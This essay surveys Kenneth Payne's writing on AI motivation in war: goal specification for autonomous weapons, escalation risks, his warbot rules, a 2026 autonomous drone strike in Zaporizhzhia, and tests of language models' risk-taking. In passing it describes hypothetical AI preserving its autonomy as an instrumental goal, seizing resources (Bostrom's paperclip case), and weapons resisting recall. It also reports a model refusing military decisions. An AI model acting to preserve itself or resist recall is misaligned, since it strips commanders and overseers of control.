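# Kenneth Payne on machine motivation, goals and misaligned intent in AI warfare

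## Human motives in war and why machines lack them, 2015 to 2018

Kenneth Payne, Professor of Strategy at King's College London, is a political psychologist who studies war and artificial intelligence (AI). His college profile, *Professor Kenneth Payne*, lists books on the Vietnam War, human evolution and AI. He told the Carnegie Council (2021) that he left academia near the end of his doctorate to become a journalist, returned around 2011 and came to AI more or less by accident.

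Since the mid-2010s Payne has asked what changes when armed forces hand some of their decisions to machines. His first answer concerned motivation, or what makes an agent prefer one outcome to another. Human motives in war come from evolution, the body and emotion. Machines lack these sources of motivation, but commanders will still give them goals. This concern overlaps with what AI researchers call misalignment, a gap between what people want from an AI system and what it pursues, although Payne came to it from the study of war and seldom used the word in these years.

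In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), his main book of this period, Payne defines strategy as "the purposeful use of violence for political ends". T. Greer, who reviewed that book and *The Psychology of Strategy* for The Strategy Bridge in 2018, observed that this definition is broad enough to include chimpanzees. But it does require a purpose, and most of Payne's early work is about where purposes come from.

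Payne takes as his guide Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War* in the decades after Napoleon. He told the Carnegie Council that he reads Clausewitz as a "proto-psychologist", somebody who asked how minds work in danger before psychology existed as a subject. Clausewitz's "genius" commander decides well on bad information, almost unconsciously, while others freeze. Clausewitz had no science to explain how the commander does this, but Payne thinks there is now enough to attempt an explanation.

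### Where the motives come from

Payne's explanation begins with the arithmetic of group fighting. In an Oxford talk of late 2016, *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence*, he relied on equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If every fighter can attack any opponent, each side loses people at a rate proportional to the other side's numbers, and fighting strength grows with the square of group size. Ten fighters can then wipe out five equally able opponents and have about √(10² − 5²), or 8.7, left. If the same people fight a series of duels, the larger group loses five. Greater numbers therefore help most in a brawl or an ambush, and chimpanzees seem to behave accordingly. Payne noted that their raiding parties typically attack when they heavily outnumber their victims and otherwise slip away.

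Larger groups were therefore safer, but they also contained strangers who might cheat or hang back, so their members had to be able to keep track of allies and rivals. Payne draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primates with a larger neocortex live in larger groups and extrapolated a group size of about 150 for humans. Payne puts the most weight on theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else thinks and intends, because it allows people both to recruit friends and to deceive enemies. Theory of mind can also be a disadvantage. In a 2014 experiment that Payne described at Oxford, pairs of players sat back to back and chose shapes, one trying to match the other's choice and the other trying to avoid a match. Chimpanzees came closer than humans to the mathematically best play. Payne attributes this to the humans trying to read each other's minds while the chimpanzees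 simply followed the rewards.

Payne argues that human motives follow from how the mind evolved. In a 2016 post on Defence in Depth, a research blog at King's, he distinguished ultimate from proximate motives. The ultimate motive, which humans share with every other animal, is to survive long enough to pass on one's genes. The main proximate motive, which shapes daily behaviour, may be a search for meaning, by which he meant understanding one's place in the world and above all among other people. Someone who misjudges that place is vulnerable, which is why social standing matters so much in his account of war. Greer cites a memo from Payne's work on Vietnam in which an official in Lyndon Johnson's administration attributed 70 per cent of the reason for escalating to avoiding humiliation, and the remaining 30 per cent to keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping its people.

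Emotion helps people prioritise these wants. Nobody in a crisis can work through every option, and feelings mark some memories and possibilities as urgent so that a person can act before all the facts are known. But emotion also distorts judgement. Anger, for instance, makes people surer of their beliefs, and strategists often choose by emotion and supply the reasons afterwards, as Ryan Shaffer (2019) notes in a review of *Strategy, Evolution, and War*. For Payne, strategy is the resulting bundle of conscious and unconscious habits, which suited life in small, competing groups and which presidents still use.

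The prehistory is the weakest part of Payne's argument. In a talk at Oxford, he compared a worldwide rate of 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 people in 2007 with about 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 in a Californian foraging community of the 1840s, and concluded that early humans faced enough violence to force them to cooperate. But the 1840s are poor evidence for the Pleistocene, the epoch in which humans evolved. Greer pointed out that archaeologists find far fewer traces of war from the Pleistocene than from the later Mesolithic, and that some 10 to 15 per cent of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first met them. Greer also thought that Payne's book didn't explain why fighters don't free-ride, since each does best by letting the others take the risks. Payne had offered an answer in the talk: constant war makes groups watch their members and deal with slackers.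 This leaves most of the problem unsolved, because people can also shirk the work of watching and punishing.

The argument about machines requires only that human motives have some biological history, whether or not war did most of the shaping. Greer also raised a more serious objection, that Payne may have described only how Westerners do strategy. Psychologists had begun to find that biases vary between cultures, and that optimism bias, which Payne discusses at length, differs between East Asian and Western populations. Aaron Cross, a US Army major who reviewed *Strategy, Evolution, and War* for Air University Press, likewise called its three historical cases, all of them Western, the weakest part of the book, and added that Payne admits as much. If culture supplies part of human motivation, a machine might acquire that part without a body, by learning from what people have written. This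 possibility becomes more prominent in Payne's later work on language models.

### What a machine would want

Payne first applied the argument to machines in an article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, written with Kareem Ayoub, then an AI researcher at Oxford. They distinguished narrow AI, which does well in one bounded setting, from general AI, which could handle many kinds of problems but which they considered a distant prospect. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), a short account of one part of the article, Payne expected narrow systems to take over tactical work such as flying, tracking targets and sifting intelligence, and to do it fast and "without being susceptible to a large range of human biases". One of his examples was a poker program, unaffected by nerves, that came out ahead of human players by finding statistical patterns in how they bet. Payne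 already saw that somebody would have to tell such systems how hard to fight and for what, a problem that became central to his later work.

The fullest early treatment of what a machine might want for itself was a two-part essay published on Defence in Depth in 2016. Payne signed the first part, *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, where he said the second would deal with motivation. The first part is about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. Its moves startled onlookers, but Payne warned against reading intuition into them. AlphaGo had played itself many times and weighed probabilities, but it could not reflect on what a move meant. He argued that meaning arises in conscious experience and that real creativity needs it. He thought a general AI would manage this eventually, but "not yet, or any time soon".

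In the second part, on Defence in Depth, Payne argued that human consciousness grows out of biological motives and also helps manage them, because it lets a person inspect a desire, imagine where it leads and decide whether to follow it. A machine without consciousness would be "an unreflective executor of whatever goals it was tasked with". Payne did not rule out a conscious machine. He called himself a functionalist, someone who thinks a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. But he doubted that a machine's consciousness would resemble a human's. Bees have bodies that die, as people do, and he guessed that human experience is closer to a bee's than to anything in a general AI spread across a network of hardware. Such a system could attend to many things at once and might not need emotions to mark the urgent ones. Its chances of reproducing would not depend on its status,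 so it would have no reason to guard its prestige or favour its kin.

These two views are in some tension, because if silicon can do the work of neurons, it is not obvious why motives should need a body. Payne's answer seems to be that bodies matter because of the problems they create. Emotions and memories are responses to hunger, death and dependence on others, and an engineer who copied them into a machine that faced none of these would get what Payne called a Frankenstein's monster, a kit of parts. That position is reasonable, but it implies that machines lack human motives because of their circumstances, which can change. A system that has to compete for resources or keep itself running, for example, faces problems of its own.

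*Strategy, Evolution, and War* places these ideas in a long history with only two revolutions. In the first, about 100,000 years ago, humans acquired language, theory of mind and elaborate cooperation. AI is now bringing the second. The book does not count nuclear weapons as a revolution, because frightened and ambitious people still decided whether to use them. It keeps the division between narrow and general AI. Tactical systems, in Cross's summary, still fit human strategic logic, though their speed and freedom from human mental shortcuts favour the attacker. General AI would not fit that logic. It would lack the survival instinct and the human need to live socially, and it would seek the best possible score on its objective where people settle for a result that is good enough. Brian Hill, a US Air Force captain who also reviewed the book for Air University Press, thought the danger lay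 in this unfamiliar way of deciding rather than in a rogue machine.

Shaffer called the book "highly speculative" and warned that readers who wanted empirical research would be disappointed. He was right about the general AI chapters, for which no evidence could have existed in 2018. Greer complained that Payne offered no testable hypotheses or models, even about people, and this fault is harder to excuse.

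### What goes missing with the emotions

Payne expected machines to avoid some human errors in strategy, though he did not see emotion only as a flaw for machines to remove. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article for the journal *Survival*, he predicted that AI advisers would escape groupthink, wishful optimism and the habit of looking only for confirming evidence. People also fight harder to keep what they hold than to take something new, which helps defenders, and he expected machines to be free of that tendency too. Both predictions assume that a system does not learn such habits from human examples. On Payne's reasoning, a machine in Johnson's place would not have been motivated by a wish to avoid humiliation.

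Payne also saw risks in machines' lack of emotion. In the *Survival* article he discussed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American strategists had theories of coolly calculated escalation, but the tapes of President Kennedy's meetings show people feeling their way through confusion and fear. Payne concluded that human psychology "is not necessarily a weakness". Theorists never managed to take emotion out of nuclear strategy, but he wrote that with AI it will be possible, "and therein lies AI's true radicalism, and perhaps its greatest risks". Two years earlier, on Defence in Depth, he had written that a passionate machine with its own agenda worried him less than one that carried out its task without empathy for the people in the way.

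The Cuban evidence is weaker than Payne's conclusion requires. The tapes show that people in the room were afraid, but not that fear held anyone back, since a calm adviser could also have seen that a nuclear exchange was a bad idea. In Vietnam, on Payne's own evidence, emotion worked against restraint. Together the two cases suggest that removing emotion will change how a crisis goes, but they give little indication of whether it will make restraint more or less likely. Shaffer reports that Payne did propose a safeguard, which was to join machines to human minds so that the hybrid keeps human motives, but those motives would include pride as well as fear.

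### Wanting and pursuing

A machine with no emotions might still have motives of some kind. A numerical objective can rank its competing goals, as emotion ranks competing wants in people, without the machine feeling anything. A homing missile turns when its target turns, as if it wanted to hit it. "Motivation" can therefore mean either a felt desire that matters to the creature that has it, or goal-directed behaviour, in which a system selects actions because they bring some outcome closer and adjusts when something blocks them.

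Payne denies that present-day machines have felt motives with evolutionary roots. In *Survival* he writes that an AI lacks "biologically and environmentally evolved emotions and motivations", though he adds that a general AI may in time develop motives of its own. He accepts that machines pursue goals. Modern AI, he writes there, "faithfully seeks to maximise its exogenous reward function", meaning a score that its designers set. He also allows that a system might form "subordinate motivations" while pursuing a goal that people gave it. In an earlier post on Defence in Depth he went further and supposed that a general AI's mission could itself require it to preserve its autonomy. It would then preserve itself as a means to an end, without fearing death. Alignment researchers call such aims instrumental goals, though Payne does not draw that comparison in the post.

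At Oxford, Payne illustrated the point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Somebody asks a very capable AI to count a hundred paperclips. It counts them, then counts again because there is a small chance it made a mistake. Since no count can make it completely certain, it seizes everything it can to keep checking. Payne said the machine "has no intention" and "is not out to get you".

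Some recent writers on AI risk similarly set feeling aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, call consciousness "a separate topic" from intelligence in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues for giving quasi-rights to autonomous systems that can "threaten or bargain", on the grounds that this would reduce the risk of conflict with them. The distinction matters in practice to a military commander because a weapon can persist, deceive or resist recall in pursuit of an objective whether or not it feels anything.

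Even pride can have a counterpart in a machine. Payne warned in *Survival* about an AI that escalates "to meet pre-specified criteria of reputation and credibility". Such a machine would feel no humiliation, but it would still have escalated in Vietnam if Johnson's officials had written into its objective the 70 per cent weight they gave to avoiding a humiliating defeat.

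## Giving goals to military machines, 2018 to 2021

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to tell it beforehand what to achieve. In his 2018 *Survival* article, Payne treated this as a new form of what social scientists call the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as a government, gives a job to an agent, such as a general, and the agent does something the principal did not want. Human agents may do this because they have interests of their own. Payne thought the machines of the time would faithfully pursue their objectives, so he worried more about the objectives themselves. He saw the main danger as being that an AI might solve a problem differently from how the people who framed it would if they had its speed and precision.

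AI researchers' term for closing this gap is goal specification, which means stating an objective so that a machine pursuing it does what its user intended. Payne used nearly the same words when he asked for close attention to "the specification of goals by humans". He told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that delegating to an AI resembles mission command, the army practice of leaving decisions to the officer closest to the action. But a commander can imagine how a human subordinate will behave, and learns over time whom to trust. Neither helps much with a system that decides in an unfamiliar way, a problem Payne called the principal–agent dilemma "on steroids".

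### Aims that change during a war

War makes goals unusually hard to specify because the people fighting it are still working out their aims. Payne argued in *Survival* that people may discover their goals, and how much they would give up for them, only once the fighting has started. A humiliating loss can make a government willing to sacrifice almost anything for an objective it had considered minor. A machine that gave no weight to prestige would still treat the objective as minor, so its aims would no longer match the government's.

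Human soldiers deal with unclear rules partly by fudging. The just-war tradition combines duties owed to each individual with a weighing of overall consequences, and Payne thought that nobody could apply both consistently. People often act first and work out afterwards which principle they followed. Whoever writes rules of engagement for a machine has to decide between these principles in advance, and no set of rules can cover every situation. Even rules that were right at the start may stop matching what a society wants. Payne asked whether the machine should then act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it calculates will best suit the future they might want. The answer could change which targets it attacks.

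A weapon can score well on its objective and still defeat its user's purpose, as in this invented example, whose numbers are not Payne's. A commander wants to keep an armoured column out of a town. The column has ten armoured vehicles, with thirty supply trucks well behind. The commander launches ten single-use drones with the objective of destroying as many enemy vehicles as possible. Each drone has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a truck and a 30 per cent chance of destroying an armoured vehicle. Sending all ten against the trucks would destroy an expected 10 × 0.9 = 9 vehicles, while sending them against the armour would destroy 10 × 0.3 = 3. The drones therefore attack the trucks and leave all ten armoured vehicles to drive into the town, although losing three might have turned the column back.

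The commander can fix this by changing the scores. If a truck is worth one point and an armoured vehicle is worth *w*, the drones will choose the armour when 0.3*w* is greater than 0.9, which means *w* must be more than three. At five points, attacking the armour is worth 15 and attacking the trucks is still worth 9. But suppose that an hour after launch the enemy offers to withdraw the column if nobody fires on it. The commander now wants no attack, but the drones' objective still gives 15 points for attacking the armour. Better scores can correct a bad description of a stable aim, but here the description was right when the commander wrote it and the aim changed afterwards.

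Payne made the same point about timing to the Carnegie Council. A commander uploads instructions to a machine, and the commander's wishes change while it is away. He added that people also pass on assumptions they have never examined. The commander in the example took for granted that "enemy vehicles" meant the ones heading for the town.

### Surprise, speed and escalation

Even a well-specified goal doesn't determine how a machine will reach it. In *Survival*, Payne observed that game-playing programs make "radical, unexpected and altogether inhuman moves", and he expected military AI to do the same. In a crisis, the other side may mistake such a move for a deliberate threat. Payne told the Carnegie Council that deterrence depends on each side understanding the other's intentions, and that new weapons disrupt that understanding before anyone has agreed how to interpret them. For instance,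 nobody knows whether a robot that disables another robot is as provocative as one that kills a crew, though Payne guessed that it isn't.

Some surprises would be plain failures. Payne warned of normal accidents, in which one fault sets off others in a complex, tightly connected system. He also described spoofing, in which an enemy alters an image so that a computer misreads it. In one experiment, researchers got a computer to identify a turtle, with great confidence, as a rifle. A weapon looking for armed men could have the right goal and still attack the wrong object.

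Speed leaves people less time to notice any of this. In *Survival*, Payne compared automated warfare with automated trading, where algorithms had already caused violent swings in financial markets. A military system that answered threats automatically might start a war that no government had chosen, then escalate it. The usual safeguard is a person who either approves each action ("in the loop") or supervises and can intervene ("on the loop"). Both take time that an enemy may not allow. Payne expected states that were less careful about this to pressure their rivals to follow, and he doubted that arms control could prevent it, since a single software upload might turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

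He also thought that AI would blur the lines at which escalation has tended to stop. Governments treat nuclear weapons as a separate class, but AI offers no comparable line because it can help with everything from logistics to nuclear targeting. Even a tactical system can affect the nuclear balance. Payne imagined shoals of underwater robots that detect the small distortions submarines cause in the earth's magnetic field. Although the robots would only find submarines, a state that relied on hidden ones to retaliate after a nuclear attack might fear that it was about to lose that ability.

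Payne cited a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as evidence about escalation. RAND published the game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Wong and colleagues, in 2020. Payne described it to the Carnegie Council from memory. The players worked at a table through an invented crisis in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies. As far as he knew, no computers took part. The players were told to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems advising or acting at the strategic level. Each side had a different mix of humans and machines, and neither was sure what the other's mix could do. Players assumed that the enemy had left more to its machines and that those machines would be quick to escalate, so they felt pressure to escalate first.

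Payne said that he did not know whether a real crisis would unfold like this, and he called for many more experiments. His caution was justified, because the game showed only how people expected machines to behave. Measuring how much of the spiral the machines caused would require a comparison with the same crisis played without them. The expectation still matters, because a government that believes its opponent has automated escalation may act on that belief even when it is false. Payne later ran his own experiment, a simulated nuclear crisis that allowed for accidental escalation.

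### Rules for warbots

*I, Warbot* (2021), Payne's next book on the subject, ends with an attempt to write down what a weapon should do. Its title refers to Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, whose robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order. According to a review in the Morning Star, Payne thought a ban on harming people was irrelevant to machines designed for violence. He also objected that Asimov's laws do not account for systems that learn and so behave in ways nobody anticipated.

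Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review for War on the Rocks, sets out the three rules that Payne proposed in their place:

- A warbot "should only kill those I want it to", and as humanely as it can.
- It "should understand my intentions, and work creatively to achieve them".
- It should "protect the humans on my side", sacrificing itself if necessary, "but not at the expense of the mission".

The second rule addresses goal specification by requiring the machine to serve the purpose behind an order. In the example above, this would have sent the drones after the armour. Salisbury takes the rule to mean that a warbot should check back with its commander but keep enough freedom to adapt without always asking permission. She notes that Payne admitted a tension between the two, though how serious it is depends on the order.

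If an order is vague, the machine has to interpret it. "Hold the town" could mean keeping the enemy out at any cost, keeping the inhabitants alive, or delaying the enemy by a day. Human officers work out what is meant from shared training and a sense of what would appal their superiors. A machine told to be creative will also settle on an interpretation, and the better it is at finding unusual solutions, the more damage a wrong interpretation can do.

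The phrase "my intentions" implies a single person with consistent wishes, but war aims usually come from ministers, generals and allies who disagree, so a machine may receive conflicting orders. Payne's rules can also conflict with each other. The surest way to protect friendly soldiers may be to fire at people whom the commander does not want dead. The third rule puts the mission above the soldiers' safety but doesn't rank their safety against the lives of bystanders.

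A machine that follows the commander's current wishes needs a working link to learn when orders change, and the enemy will try to jam that link. A machine that acts on its prediction of the commander's future wishes could override its current orders. The safest choice is probably for the machine to follow the last order it received, inside a set area and for a set time, and then stop. That would sacrifice much of the creativity Payne asked for, and the drones in the example would still have kept attacking during the truce offer unless their time had run out.

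All three rules also depend on the morals of whoever "I" refers to. Payne reminded the Carnegie Council that soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. His rules give warbots no such duty, so a machine could follow all three for a commander who wanted civilians dead, as long as it killed them humanely.

### What Payne left to people

Because war aims are hard to state, Payne wanted people to keep choosing them. He told the Carnegie Council that strategy means asking what an opponent is thinking, how hard that opponent will fight, and "What do I want, even?" He thought machines struggled with such questions because they lacked imagination and empathy. In *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, a review for *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hoffman (2023) quotes Payne's conclusion in the book that warbots will be "incredible combatants, but limited strategists".

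*I, Warbot* supports this partly with Margaret Boden's division of creativity into three kinds. Exploratory creativity searches within a known set of possibilities, combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity changes what counts as a possibility. Machines were clearly good at exploration. Hoffman reports that Payne credited machines with combinatorial creativity too, while Salisbury argues that what looks like combination is only very fast exploration. Both reviewers consider transformational creativity beyond machines.

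That claim was about the systems of 2021, and AI has become far more versatile since. The argument from wants has held up better because it does not depend on how clever the machine is. A capable adviser might describe a government's aims more clearly than its ministers could, but the ministers would still have to decide whether to adopt them. The argument from empathy is weaker because humans can fail at empathy too, as Payne's own example shows. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay urged an invasion of Cuba. When President Kennedy asked how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond, LeMay said Khrushchev would do nothing. LeMay had failed at what Payne called a fairly basic step of strategy.

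If machines fight and people choose the aims, people must make the decisions above some level of command. Payne called this human decision point a "firebreak". Nuclear strategists use the word differently, for a line in a crisis that both sides treat as different in kind. Payne put his firebreak somewhere between the strategic level and the operational level, where commanders join separate fights into a campaign, but said it was "not really clear where that is". He found it entirely plausible that an autonomous system would run operations and decide when to bring up reserves.

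Payne's example of the F-35 fighter shows why the point is hard to locate. The pilot pulls the trigger, but relies on a picture that the aircraft's software has assembled from many sensors. Formally, the person decides, but the machine has already narrowed the choices. Moving the decision up to a general or a president doesn't solve this if AI also filters the intelligence they receive.

Payne told the Carnegie Council that the world was "a very long way" from a general AI that could have its own motivations, and said that he was less sure about AI than about human minds. This now looks too cautious about general ability, since many forecasters in late 2026 expect general AI within a few years. But Payne was talking about two developments together, and general ability may arrive before people can agree whether a machine has motives of its own. His concern about badly stated goals would apply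 to a machine with general ability even if it had no such motives.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*), reject even the division of labour between tactical machines and human strategists. They argue that command at every level needs abduction, or reasoning from scattered clues to a likely explanation. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases, and they hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. They also accuse Payne of inconsistency because in *I, Warbot* he describes some aspects of war as "less bounded" and later treats war as unbounded. A bounded problem, like chess, has fixed rules and a limited set of moves.

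The two statements are compatible if Payne meant that war as a whole has no fixed limits but some tasks within it do. A dogfight is fairly bounded because the aircraft obey known physics and each pilot's aim is clear. The evidence is mixed even for dogfights. A program beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated one in 2020, but Hunter and Bowen cite Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who found the contest poor evidence because a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complex ones.

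More importantly, this defence of Payne works only if an army can separate a tactical task from the wider war, which Hunter and Bowen deny. One topic of their interview on the podcast Angry Planet was "Targeting things is a command decision". Their view of machine learning is harder to maintain now that language models routinely propose explanations for unfamiliar facts, but their objection about targeting doesn't depend on it. Even if a machine correctly recognises a fuel tank, somebody still has to judge whether destroying it serves any purpose and who is nearby.

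### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its final target without a human operator. According to The Insider's summary of the findings, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators had directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and its developers had reportedly trained its targeting system to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered fragments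 over the area.

The evidence that the drone acted alone comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to their account in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's report, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was sending radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. The computer from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and they said it held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the system would attack. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The evidence for autonomy is therefore strong, but most of it comes from one side in the war.

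The drone crashed into a building in its way because of a navigation error, which no choice of target class would have prevented. But the choice of target explains why an error there was likely to kill civilians. Somebody sent a bomb to a petrol station in a city and set it to look for tanks of flammable gas. A detector that only recognises gas tanks does not detect the people beside them. If the drone had flown perfectly, it would have exploded at the tanks, possibly with worse results.

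Whether the target class was badly chosen depends on what the operators wanted. If they wanted to destroy fuel in a city and did not care who died, the class suited them, and the drone's behaviour differed from their intention only in the collision. In that case most of the wrong lies in the human goal, and specifying that goal better would have helped the drone achieve it more efficiently. If they wanted to hit fuel supplies and spare civilians, they gave the drone an objective that left out half of what they wanted, as the commander did with the trucks.

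In either case the drone could not have followed Payne's second rule as Salisbury reads it, because it had no antenna and could not check back with its commander. The human decision point was also far lower than the one Payne described in 2021. People chose the petrol station, and software was to choose what to hit when the drone arrived. Meduza notes that earlier systems used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had picked. Ukraine has also been testing drones that choose their own targets, in Russian-annexed Crimea.

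## Language models that pick up human habits of mind, 2023 to 2025

The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone could recognise a gas tank but could not work out what anybody intended. A few years earlier, Payne had thought AI in general shared this limitation. In *Minds Make Strategy* (2021), he wrote that AI "makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors" and so struggles to gauge intentions in something as open-ended as strategy.

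Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, changed Payne's view of machines. In *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he still held that machines "do not feel and did not evolve via natural selection", and he was sure that they were not conscious. But he now thought that they take in a good deal of human psychology through language. Researchers had tried to write human knowledge into machines by hand, but those systems failed in new situations. Language offered a shortcut because it already contains people's ways of sorting and judging the world. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy likened a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, while General LeMay likened holding back to appeasement at Munich. Each comparison implies a course of action, and a model that learns how people use the comparison can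 learn the implication too.

### Would Russia invade?

Payne tested this on a model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He asked it to rate the probability of an invasion on the scale used in British intelligence assessments. In nine runs out of ten it answered "likely", which Payne gives as 60 to 79 per cent. Its reasons included President Putin's defensiveness, secrecy and sensitivity to slights. It also suggested that Fiona Hill, a leading American specialist on Russia, might have oversimplified Putin's psychology.

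Nine answers out of ten show that the model was consistent, but they all concern one event, so they are weak evidence of its skill as a forecaster. A model that called every threatened invasion likely would have done just as well. Suppose such a model gave a 70 per cent chance of invasion in each of ten crises, and only one ended in invasion. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for invasion, 0 for peace), so lower scores are better. The model would average 0.45, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 per cent every time. Payne reported no comparison with crises that ended peacefully, and he knew how this one had ended when he asked. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, so the training data probably contained plenty of warnings by human analysts. The test does show that a model could give a coherent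 account of a leader's motives, which Payne had not expected of AI in 2021.

### Risk when losing and when winning

Payne's next work was more systematic. It belongs to machine psychology, which studies regular patterns in how AI models judge and decide, and does not assume that they feel anything. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, he described the models' psychology as similar to human psychology in some respects and very different in others.

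Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested models against prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they accept more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. For example, most people take a certain £50 over a coin toss for £100, even though the average gain is the same. But when they must choose between a certain loss of £50 and a coin toss to lose £100 or nothing, many prefer the toss, though the average loss is also the same.

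In the usual formula, a gain of *x* has a subjective value of *x*^σ and a loss of *x* has a value of −λ*x*^σ. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human benchmarks of 0.67 for σ and 2.63 for λ. Leaving aside how people distort probabilities, the certain gain of £50 is then worth about 14 and the toss for £100 about 11, so the formula favours the certain gain. For losses, the certain £50 is worth about −36 and the toss about −29, so it favours the toss. λ measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. It multiplies the values of both losses, so it does not affect the choice between them. Payne's experiment offered either gains or losses but never a mixture, so it could show whether models take more risk when losing but could not measure loss aversion in this narrower sense.

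Payne used five models: GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic with and without extended reasoning, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make military decisions. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50 per cent chance of one point, or a 25 per cent chance of two points, so every option was worth half a point on average. In the military scenarios, the options were to negotiate, match the other side's forces, or escalate. Each model faced each version 25 times. Together with a purely mathematical version, this produced 2,550 decisions. The table gives the share of decisions in which the models took either risky option.

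| Scenario | Described as a loss | Described as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | 75.8% | 45.4% |
| Border dispute | 74.8% | 32.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75.2% | 60.0% |
| Trade route | 12.0% | 17.9% |
| Business merger | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Career change | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| Sports championship | 92.0% | 11.2% |

Payne's figures don't support the claim in his abstract that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. On his risk scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the shift between the two descriptions averaged about 0.3 in the maritime crisis and 0.4 in the English border dispute, but about 1.7 in the civilian championship scenario. The military effects were more uniform, though. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and military scenario, the models took more risk when the text described a loss, and nine of these shifts were statistically significant.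 The extra risk was also moderate. In the English scenarios, the models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions, and Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy prompts them to act as responsible statesmen.

The two descriptions differed in substance as well as wording. In the championship, the coach in the "gain" version is level with two minutes left, while the coach in the "loss" version is 15 points behind and has good reason to gamble. In the military scenarios, the "gain" version presents the crisis as a chance to expand, while the "loss" version has an enemy occupying land belonging to the model's side. International law and ordinary morality treat these cases differently, and in one answer o3 justified matching the enemy's forces partly as "self-defence". Some of the effect may therefore reflect a sensible distinction between defending territory and seizing it.

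When Payne put the problem to GPT-4o and o3 in mathematical symbols, the framing effect disappeared. Both models almost always answered that they were indifferent, and when he made them choose, they took the certain option every time. He concluded that the bias is in the language of the scenarios. But in the worked answers he quotes, o3 begins from a linear value function, under which a loss counts as much as an equal gain. That assumption rules out a framing effect, so the mathematical version is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it looks.

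### Human choices by other routes

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and found that prospect theory described the choices of five models acceptably. Their estimates of loss aversion ranged from almost nothing to well above the human figure. When they replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", the choices changed, even though the phrases were matched to the meaning each model had assigned to them. They therefore warn against treating a fitted number as a model's settled attitude to risk.

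*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models with 360 people, poses a sharper challenge. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose whichever lottery paid more on average, and describing the outcomes as gains rather than losses made little difference. Conversational models were more sensitive to this framing than the people were. No leading model closely resembled the human group; the best correlation was 0.42. Payne, by contrast, had found no consistent difference between reasoning models and other models.

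Both results can be right, because the tasks were different. Ge and colleagues used bare lotteries in which one option had the higher average payoff, so a model could calculate an answer. Payne made every average equal, so calculation could not identify a better option and the story could influence the choice more. Real crises are more like Payne's stories than like lotteries, although their options are rarely so evenly matched.

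Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, also found that context affects models' choices, and that reasoning at length does not reliably remove the effect. They asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the text presented the purchase as a treat as when it presented it as a routine errand. People behave similarly. According to the theory that the paper tested, this is because people in the mood for a treat care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26 per cent of cases, so the theory usually does not explain why their choices resembled people's.

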